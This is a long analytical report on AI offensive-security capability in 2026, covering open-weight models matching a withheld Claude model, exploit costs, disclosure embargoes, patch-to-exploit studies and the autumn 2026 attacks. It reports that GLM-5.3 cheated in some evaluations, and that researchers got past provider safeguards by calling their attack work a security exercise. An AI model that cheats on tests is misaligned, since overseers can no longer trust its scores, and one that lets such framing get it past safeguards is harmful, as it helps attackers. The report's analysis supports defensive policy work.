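Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheaper, and the report presents Anthropic's safeguards favourably. The report also supports the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, by presenting GLM-5.3 as the danger that Glasswing gave time to prepare for. In June, when Anthropic wanted to resume selling Fable 5, it had stressed how much other models could already do.

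Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen. That is close to the 57 per cent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July, although the two used different set-ups. On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for security work. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

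*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations. Scores on tests that a model can cheat may overstate its skill. Z.ai's own figures also show GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at attack. The two scored about the same on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, at 84.5 and 83.8 per cent. But Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, and it completed 247 exploit tasks in a six-hour test, against 130 for GLM-5.3. This gap is probably real, because Z.ai had little reason to publish figures that favoured a competitor.

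### Kimi K3.1 Pro beside Mythos 5

Mythos 5 kept its lead over open models for about five months, at least on one kind of test. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds the two about equal on three new simulated networks, a level no open model had reached before.

The new networks were harder to attack than the old one. The first copies the network of a small company that has followed basic security advice by running antivirus software on every machine and switching off the weaker ways of logging in. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model finished the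 hardest network. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success is too small to show which model is better, and the test could have missed a fairly large real difference.

Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro ran in the same harness with the same hacking tools. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that the testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot released it. Kimi refused none of their requests, so members of the public can get the same performance from it as the testers did, whereas almost nobody has access to Mythos 5 without safeguards.

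The institute concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July. By December, Anthropic had a better model than Mythos 5, so hosted models had improved too. The gap does little to help defenders, whose networks have to withstand the attacks that downloadable models make possible, even if hosted models are better.

### Running costs and hardware

Open models were cheaper than similarly capable hosted models in every comparison the UK institute made. The table lists what developers charge for using the models on their own services, so running a private copy may cost more or less.

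| Work | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run of the 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One real bug found in Semgrep's test | Opus 4.8: $1.04 | Kimi K3: $0.33. GLM-5.3: $0.15 |

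DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap to run, but it got less far through the network than a mid-range Claude model from seven months earlier. The last row comes from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, where GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 each found only about one in seven of the bugs.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. If that covers only the successful runs, and failed runs cost as much, an attacker should expect to spend about $140 for each success, because Kimi succeeds in three of ten attempts. Le Fil IA puts the cost of a reliable attack on Chrome at $20.40 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3. A criminal who expects a ransom could easily afford either attack.

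Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in April 2026 that the hardware these models need limits who can use them, and he revisited that judgement in October. The argument is persuasive for the largest models. Few people own the 64 specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for K3, and anyone who pays Moonshot per token instead is using a hosted model, so Moonshot can monitor and block their traffic.

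But an attacker with money or a stolen account could run an open model on rented cloud servers that they control, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Other companies also host open models and sell access to them, so a person banned by one host can look for a less careful one. The Chrome attack with GLM-5.3 Flash suggests that the lighter versions, which need fewer machines, are not far behind the full models in capability. Hardware probably keeps casual criminals from running the best open models privately, but it is a much weaker obstacle for organised groups and states.

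Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks those groups gain more from privacy than from the last small improvements in a model's skill. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that a private agent could change it by helping with every stage of a break-in, from getting in to staying in and spreading, with no company watching. On this view, an open model can transform crime well before it matches Mythos at writing exploits. The OALABS case partly supports this argument, since that attacker did a great deal with older models. But he used hosted models whose developers did not stop him, so privacy would have helped him little until someone began to enforce the rules.

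### Copying from hosted models

American officials point to distillation to explain how quickly Chinese developers catch up. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that the company had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If distillation does shorten the lag, every hosted model that a developer opens to the public helps its rivals, and limits on bulk use would protect the head start as well as the developer's profits.

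The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses the accusation to explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few of them. A model trained on those answers would pick up Claude's programming skill but not its skill at exploits. If so, safety classifiers would also keep the most dangerous skill out of copied models, an effect their makers rarely mention.

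The idea is plausible, but K3's scores cannot confirm it. Opus 4.6 was also good at programming and poor at exploits, so a model can have this profile without being a copy. The dates also weaken the accusation as Kratsios made it. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. An ordinary customer therefore had about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers, and less time to train on the later ones. Moonshot might still have used those answers in a last stage of training, or used earlier Claude models.

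GLM-5.3's skill at exploits is hard to explain by distillation alone. The model roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploits in August, although Anthropic's safeguards were meant to stop the public from getting exploits from its models. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 on practice tasks, which wouldn't require copying exploits. In such training, a computer can check whether an attack worked, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers. Distillation may well have given Chinese developers a better general model to start from, as the NSA's September warning implies, but nobody has published an estimate of how many months it saves them.

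Access to chips may also limit Chinese models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, the founder of SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive model. These shortages may explain why Chinese models remain behind, but in security they are no more than about seven months behind.

### How long the head start lasted

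Anthropic gave the first Glasswing partners Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Z.ai kept to its two-week timetable, it released GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days later. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most 87 days before that release. Everyone outside the programme had only public models and the fixes that partners released.

This was shorter than almost anyone had forecast. Anthropic had expected others to match Mythos in six to 18 months, and in early June it still thought many companies would need another six to 12. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that GLM would reach "Mythos class" before the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai needed about two months to reach that level on Anthropic's exploit tests.

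The date when Mythos Preview's head start ended depends on what counts as a match. It had ended in August by the two exploit tests, but not by Epoch AI's index, where a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the hosted models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Hosted rivals such as GPT-5.5 had also been available for much of this time, so an attacker who could get past their safeguards had a shorter wait for some kinds of work. The 143 days are best read as the time before anyone could download a model with Mythos Preview's most worrying skill.

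Commey's model gives a rough estimate of how much such a period helps defenders. Suppose attackers had no substitute until 28 August, which gave defenders 143 days, and that a defender has the same chance of finishing its repairs on any given day. A defender who needs 90 days on average would finish in time with a probability of 1 − e^(−143/90), or about 80 per cent. One who needs a year on average has a 32 per cent chance. The open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by autumn, so many of them were evidently closer to the slower defender.

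Z.ai's extra two weeks raised each chance by only about three percentage points. If Z.ai had held back the weights for six months, the slow defender's chance would have risen to 57 per cent, provided nobody else published an equally capable model first. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If that ended the head start in the middle of the month, the chance would have stopped at about 46 per cent.

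### Proposals to test or delay open releases

One proposal is for outside evaluators to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, as happened with Moonshot's K3. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model 11 days before the weights were due, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the due date. The hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and they had no power to stop the release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, when the weights were already public. Defenders could still use it as a warning, but it was too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

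A test reduces the risk only if its result affects what the developer does. A developer could agree to delay releasing the weights when a model passes some level of skill, and give defenders the hosted version in the meantime. That level would be hard to set, for the reasons the harness experiments showed. A test that finds no danger is also weaker evidence for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model can respond when a user discovers a better harness, while an open-weight developer has to foresee it before release. It therefore makes sense to test open models as attackers will use them, with their refusals removed and in the best harness available.

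AISI adds that developers can reduce the risk through training, safeguards, audits and access control, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety. Training a model without the dangerous skills would be the most durable of these measures if it worked. In security, however, it would also remove some of the skills needed for repair, because a model that cannot recognise a memory error cannot fix one.

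Delay also hurts defenders. Open models let an organisation keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its own code, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Researchers who study how models work inside often need the weights. Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 in July because Z.ai had published it a month earlier without delay. A small project may be able to look for flaws only because a scan costs as little as 15 cents per real bug. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the release gave both sides of the debate something to cite. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within days by warning about open models whose security skills are at or near the best, though he too has a competing product to sell.

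These benefits are a reason to prefer a short delay to a ban. Almost all of them would still arrive after three or six months, whereas a mistaken release can't be undone. Delay is most justified when a model would be the first to make a new skill available to everyone, and there is little reason to delay one that only matches what people can already download.

Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but enforcing such rules would be harder. The US government has power over American developers, and over the American cloud companies and download sites that make foreign models easy to use. It cannot stop a company in Beijing from putting files online. Barring American sites from hosting those files would mostly inconvenience people who obey the law, many of them defenders, while attackers downloaded the files elsewhere.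 Uren, writing in Lawfare, treats this as a reason to give up on containment altogether.

The Chinese government has legal power over these developers that Washington lacks, and Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese developer will accept some limits voluntarily. But Z.ai also has reasons to publish. Its shares rose more than 2,000 per cent between its January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for narrowing the American lead. If a rule had bound Z.ai but not Moonshot, attackers would have downloaded Moonshot's model instead, and a rule that bound both would still not cover developers in other countries. Limits on open weights could therefore lengthen a head start only if the few governments with capable developers adopted them at about the same time. At the pace of development in 2026, they would have had less than five months from the first warning to do so.

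## Bugs that others can find again, and fixes that give bugs away

The first Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos Preview for 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That time helped users only if fixes reached their machines before attackers could use the bugs. Attackers might find the bugs themselves or work them out from the published fixes.

### What an embargo assumes

Embargoes are part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and both keep it secret until a fix is ready. The maker may also warn distributors, who package the software for others, so they can prepare their own updates.

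Even when this secrecy works, it leaves users vulnerable for longer, because fewer people can help to write and test the fix. The embargo is worth it if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. If they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it each day, they have about a 7 per cent chance over a week and a 60 per cent chance over 90 days.

The alternative is to repair the flaw in public, which may be faster but tells attackers about it on the first day. Suppose a team needs 30 days to finish a fix in private and ten days in public. If it works in public, attackers know about the flaw for all ten days. If it works in private and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of discovering the flaw each day, they know about it for about four days on average, so secrecy is better. If the daily chance is 5 per cent, they know about it for about 15 days on average, and working in public is better.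 The two methods give attackers the same average time when the daily chance is just under 3 per cent.

### The argument on oss-security

In April 2026, maintainers began to argue about how likely it had become that someone else would find the same bug. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started the discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he wrote that researchers using language models were sending his projects a seemingly endless flood of reports. He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw found this way, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that companies train hosted models on their users' conversations, so one user's discovery might later reach another.

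Replying in the same thread, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public. He worried less about training than about parallel discovery, since a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can find the same bug for a criminal. He added that maintainers who discuss an embargoed flaw with a hosted model should assume they have broken the embargo, because a service holding many such conversations would be a very attractive target for attackers. A model running on the maintainer's own machine avoids this problem.

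Willy Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux developer, already worked much as Bachmeyer advised. He removed unnecessary details from the public description of a fix, merged it and issued a release. He thought embargoes now harmed security, because they left users exposed to anyone who happened to find the same problem. He also thought the strength of the model mattered little, since a determined attacker could run a small one several times. The tests of small models on the bugs Mythos Preview found support him only in part, since repeated runs don't help with a flaw that the model never detects.

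Some of Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes, and Stanley passed on their three arguments the next day. Some business contracts forbid a provider to let its model learn from a customer's data. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the 90-day maximum for embargoes in his projects. These two points answer only the worry about training, while the third addresses parallel discovery. Hosted models are slow and expensive, the colleagues said, so claiming that anyone can find a flaw with one is like claiming that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. But AISLE had scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel for less than $100 in fees.

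The sharpest objection came in May from the sales address of a company, ROI AI (2026), which argued that public reports help attackers and rush maintainers, who could work at their own pace if the reports were private. But the company accepted that maintainers could reasonably work on a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details. Tarreau was doing something close to this, so the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested.

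### How often separate people find the same bug

As evidence, Bachmeyer quotes a message from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux. Lang wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue during its embargo. Kernel developers saw duplicate reports too. In *Documentation*, a discussion of proposed changes to the kernel's security rules, Tarreau (2026) reported on 6 May that duplicates had become far more common, with up to three reports of the same bug within two days. On 8 May, he put the previous week's rate at about one duplicate a day. He had also asked a model on his own machine to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and without any hint it found a bug that someone else had recently published.

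The OpenSSL flaw that AISLE reported 63 days before Anthropic did is another example. A 90-day embargo that began with AISLE's report would still have been in force when Anthropic's report arrived.

ROI AI doubted that duplicates were common. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that this proved little, because most maintainers had probably stopped telling people that their reports were invalid.

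None of these figures gives the chance that someone will find a particular flaw again. Tarreau does not say how many reports arrived in total, and one duplicate a day is a much higher rate among three reports than among 50. Attackers don't report what they find, so their discoveries are missing from the count. An average could also mislead. If half of all flaws are so easy that several people find them within a week, and nobody finds the other half again for a year, a single embargo policy will be wrong for one half or the other. Tarreau, who had used such tools, similarly said that luck and the user's guidance mattered a lot, so a skilled person might occasionally find something that nobody else had.

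A second report of a flaw is a sign that it is easy to find. Bachmeyer suggests that maintainers could then drop the embargo and hurry to fix it. This may be too late, because an attacker may have found the flaw before the second honest reporter did.

### The Linux kernel's new rule

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He meant bugs found with ordinary AI tools, not those that took special hardware or an effort on the scale of a state's. Another participant, Joshua Peisach, objected that a flaw anyone could find was still hard to spot until somebody pointed it out, and that publishing it would draw the attention of many people who had never looked. Tarreau answered that models had become good enough to search for such flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, backed Torvalds after seeing many duplicate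 reports himself.

The kernel's documentation maintainer accepted the change on 12 May, according to Tarreau, and it became part of Linux 7.1's documentation (Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Under the current rules, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*). The finder posts the fix and a description to a public list, but sends the reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, only to the maintainers. Attackers can then see what changed but do not get a working demonstration.

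People who find a flaw without AI can still report it privately. Once a fix is ready, they or an affected company can ask the security team to delay publishing it by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The only valid reason for a delay is to give distributors time to test the fix and prepare a large release.

The final rule is broader than Torvalds's reasoning. It covers all AI assistance, so it treats a flaw that only a withheld model could find the same as one that any chatbot could find. Publishing a flaw of the first kind reveals it to people who could not have found it without that model. The rule also relies on reporters to admit that they used AI.

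Other projects were moving in the same direction. In a message that Bachmeyer quotes, Alan Coopersmith said that the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seemed to agree. These are DNS servers, which help computers find websites by name. Stanley made a milder decision, to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

### The load on maintainers

Maintainers also had a practical reason to abandon secrecy. Stanley wrote that his projects could no longer manage so many private reports without accidents, and that embargoes were breaking before distributors had enough warning. Developers were also using hosted models to cope with the work, sometimes on flaws that were still under embargo. If he made reports public at once, many more people could help.

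In the kernel project, private handling adds work because the automatic tests and review tools run on publicly posted patches. Most reports to the security team turn out to describe ordinary bugs. Maintainers sometimes ignore AI-assisted reports altogether because their quality is so poor, so they may miss a real flaw. Bachmeyer writes that worthless AI submissions forced curl to end its bug bounty, which paid people for reports. Ending the bounty removes a reason to send bad reports, but it also takes the reward away from good researchers.

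The kernel's developers now ask for short reports in plain text, with a tested reproducer and, where possible, a tested fix. This moves some of the work back to the person who has the model. Tarreau noticed that AI tools seemed to read the project's rules and mostly follow them, so better instructions might improve the reports directly.

ROI AI's remedy was to have AI agents filter the reports. Bachmeyer objected that an agent might throw out a genuine flaw, and that a model may not detect false reports it generated itself. In the independent rerun of AISLE's scanner, an extra check by the same model removed most of the false alarms, which suggests that filtering can work better than he feared. But that trial had only one known flaw, and a large project would lose real reports even if the filter made few mistakes.

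### How a fix reveals the flaw

A bug is even harder to keep secret after someone has written the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in public code and the fixed version reaching users. Firefox has one because Mozilla adds changes to the browser's public source code before releasing them to users.

Mozilla therefore disguises its security fixes. Its *Fixing Security Bugs* tells developers not to mention security when they describe a change. If they must test a fix on Mozilla's public servers, they can combine it with other work or present it as something like a performance improvement. Mozilla usually keeps the bug report private for about six months. The disguise works if attackers cannot pick out the few important changes, or need longer to understand them than Mozilla needs to ship the release.

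Researchers tested this defence twice in 2026. In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models could turn known fixes into exploits. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described a harder test that Epoch AI ran with the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Ament and colleagues |
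| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview and five other Claude models | GLM-5.3 |
| Starting point | 18 changes that the researchers knew to be security fixes | Public information available by each release date |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own | Six releases of the full browser |
| Result | Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18 flaws; the best other model exploited 2 | A working attack on all six releases |
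| Time | About 12 hours for all eight exploits | 12 hours for the fastest attack, with a limit of 48 |

### Anthropic's study of published fixes

Xiao and colleagues chose fixes that Mozilla shipped in Firefox 148 and 149. The median fix appeared in public code 19 days before its release. The researchers gave each model the changed code, a version of the engine with the flaw, a version without it, and a few basic facts, but not the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the bug.

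The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which shows that the model has identified the flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 for 11. The second task was to turn the crash into an attack that could read a file outside the engine's sandbox. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour. The fix for that flaw had been public for 18 days when Firefox 148, the release that included it, came out.

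Attackers used to take much longer. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 flaws in Windows. Its source code is not public, so the models had to compare compiled programs, the form in which Microsoft ships its updates. Mythos Preview still built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. None of the other models built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those.

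A Windows fix becomes visible when Microsoft releases it, so the danger comes from slow installation. Under Microsoft's managed update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of a company's devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first device received the update.

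Anthropic's security researchers conclude that one person could turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The study does not test that, because the researchers themselves built the harness, selected the fixes and checked the results. They had also switched off the safeguards on the public models, and the Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, not the full browser with its other defences.

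### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

Ament and colleagues left more of the work to the model, GLM-5.3, which had to recognise which recent changes were disguised security fixes, choose which flaws to use and get through the defences of a complete browser. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it worked without further help after an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release.

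The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. GLM-5.3 succeeded against every version of Firefox that was current between 17 September and 26 October. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. They spent about the same on Chrome and did not get a comparable attack, so comparing Firefox's $1,000 with Chrome's $100,000 would be misleading. Ament and colleagues also warn that the failure is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They say better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and they name Kimi K3.1 Pro,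 whose weights came out in November.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox used a flaw revealed by a published fix, but they also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published, to get past the browser's normal protections. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found this second flaw on its own in every attempt. This supports Bachmeyer's claim in April that a model will give similar results to different people who ask similar questions. Anyone else attacking Firefox with GLM-5.3 that month might well have found the flaw too, and an embargo would not have protected against them.

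No provider's safeguards stopped the work, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. They stopped once the web page worked. A criminal would still have to bring victims there, avoid detection and use the stolen files.

### How Mozilla responded

The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That release had 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, though not necessarily impossible.

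Mozilla had begun preparing for this problem before Anthropic's June study by moving Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the browser has followed a faster release cycle since September.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models had found earlier. In late October the Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley explained that the company would try staggering its fixes. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws to take over Firefox, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox around it. If Mozilla never exposes fixes for both layers at the same time, a published fix will give an attacker only half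 of what they need. Mozilla has not announced when it will start.

Staggering would not have stopped all of Epoch AI's attacks, because GLM-5.3 supplied a missing part itself. The plan works only if Mozilla has already found and removed the flaws that an attacker's model could use to complete the attack. Mozilla also has to coordinate several development processes, and Holley does not want the plan to slow repairs.

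### What this means for a head start

Suppose a maintainer receives a report on the first day of a head start and publishes a fix after 14 days. A release containing the fix follows 19 days later, and most users install it within another week. These users are safe after 40 days, well within the 143 days before GLM-5.3's release. But for the last 26 of those days, the fix is public and most users do not have it.

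While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, few attackers could make full use of those 26 days. In the June study, the best public model built only two exploits from the Firefox fixes, even without safeguards, while Mythos Preview built eight. Restricting a model that is good at building exploits gives defenders time to ship fixes as well as find flaws, a benefit that doesn't show up in comparisons of bug-finding alone.

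GLM-5.3 removed much of that benefit. Since August, anyone able to run the model has been able to use it to study new fixes. Antipov reports that since February, when Mozilla began using leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the company has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla thinks that early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. But each fix can also help a weaker model find the flaw it repairs, so even a defender with a lead of several months in finding flaws may have only days to get the fixes installed.

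People who never install a fix are worse off once it is released, because it makes the flaw on their machines easier to find. Finding fewer flaws would not be a sensible answer, since attackers would eventually find the rest themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

Faster releases give attackers less time to use a published fix against users who don't have it yet. If an attacker needs two days to turn a published fix into an attack and the release comes after 19, users are exposed for 17 days before they can install it. Releasing after seven days would reduce that to five. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix may spend time in a test version first, so the wait can still be longer than seven days. Browser makers need several days of testing to avoid shipping an update that breaks something, and users do not always install updates straight away.

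Ament and colleagues also advise projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. The kernel's rule for flaws found with AI is almost the opposite, partly because the two projects reach their users differently. Mozilla ships Firefox itself, so it could publish a fix and an update at nearly the same time. Kernel developers depend on public review, and many people get Linux from distributors that prepare their own updates. Keeping a kernel fix private would therefore lose more help from reviewers and still leave a delay between publication and the update. Privacy also protects a fix only until the release, since Mythos Preview could work from compiled Windows programs. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same, but they expect the threat to grow.

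Mozilla's written guidance says that AI tools often make it pointless to withhold the test for a fixed bug, though developers should still do so when the flaw is unusually hard to work out. But Antipov reports that Mozilla now keeps these tests secret again until the fix is released. This removes one clue to the flaw, but Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws without seeing the tests. Until the tests are published, outside developers also can't use them to check that the bug has not come back.

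Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws. They recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of attack. These measures would help even when users are slow to update, but projects would have to replace or change a lot of working code.

None of this helps much with equipment that its owners rarely update. Xiao and colleagues worry about medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance dates or depend on a supplier for new software. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers are especially concerned about routers and phones, where an update can take weeks or months to arrive. By comparison, GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each Firefox release.

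## The attacks of autumn 2026

From about 28 August 2026, anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as the withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The following months were the first chance to test predictions about such a release. Some people had predicted a disaster, while others thought little would change.

### The predictions

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes three warnings from the week of the Mythos announcement. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) for nearly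 all software. "It would be chaos," he added. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

Lambert made the opposite claim around the beginning of October. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would seem to accelerate existing trends rather than pose a new kind of risk.

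Wiblin and Mowshowitz were discussing a scenario in which attackers got a model in April, before anyone had used it to repair software. Lambert judged that scenario by what happened in September, after the first Glasswing partners had had months to find and fix flaws. Even an autumn without attacks would have been weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done, because the repairs might have prevented attacks.

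### Black October

Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, reports that security professionals began using that name in the third week of October because of the number of attacks and the level of risk. The most disruptive problem was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP that could let an attacker take over a website's server without logging in. About 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

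*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes how the two PHP flaws became public. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but PHP's maintainers set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it and they could not agree on a fix. In 2026 two security companies, Calif and Wiz, each found both flaws and built exploits for them, using the hosted models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who apparently did not know the flaws were under embargo then mentioned them on a public forum, and the maintainers brought the release of the fix forward by a day, to 21 October. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were using the flaws before the official fix came out, and governments and companies took websites offline while they installed it.

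Some of the attacks succeeded. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026), Palo Alto Networks found attackers using the flaws against the management pages of its products. The company was a launch partner in Glasswing, but early access to Mythos Preview did not protect it from a flaw in a component that others maintain.

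Other serious flaws appeared at about the same time. One in GitLab, a system that programmers use to store and manage code, got the highest severity rating because it let attackers run programs on the server without an account. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers used it against the project that develops Alpine, a version of Linux.

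However, the danger was smaller than the number of exploits in circulation suggested. Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that analysts at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Silcock cites critics who say that language models often produce "exploits" that rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the attacker can already upload files to the server. On 22 October, Scribner wrote that many organisations had so far avoided massive harm.

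PHP2Shell is poor evidence about open-weight models, because researchers found the flaws with hosted models. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. A failed embargo gave attackers their opportunity, and they could then have exploited the flaws with any model or without one.

### Reports of rising attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) summarises the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining agentic frameworks, originally built by security testers to test their clients' defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let a model carry out a long attack with little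 supervision.

The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The framework getting the most attention was Artex, which attackers had reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

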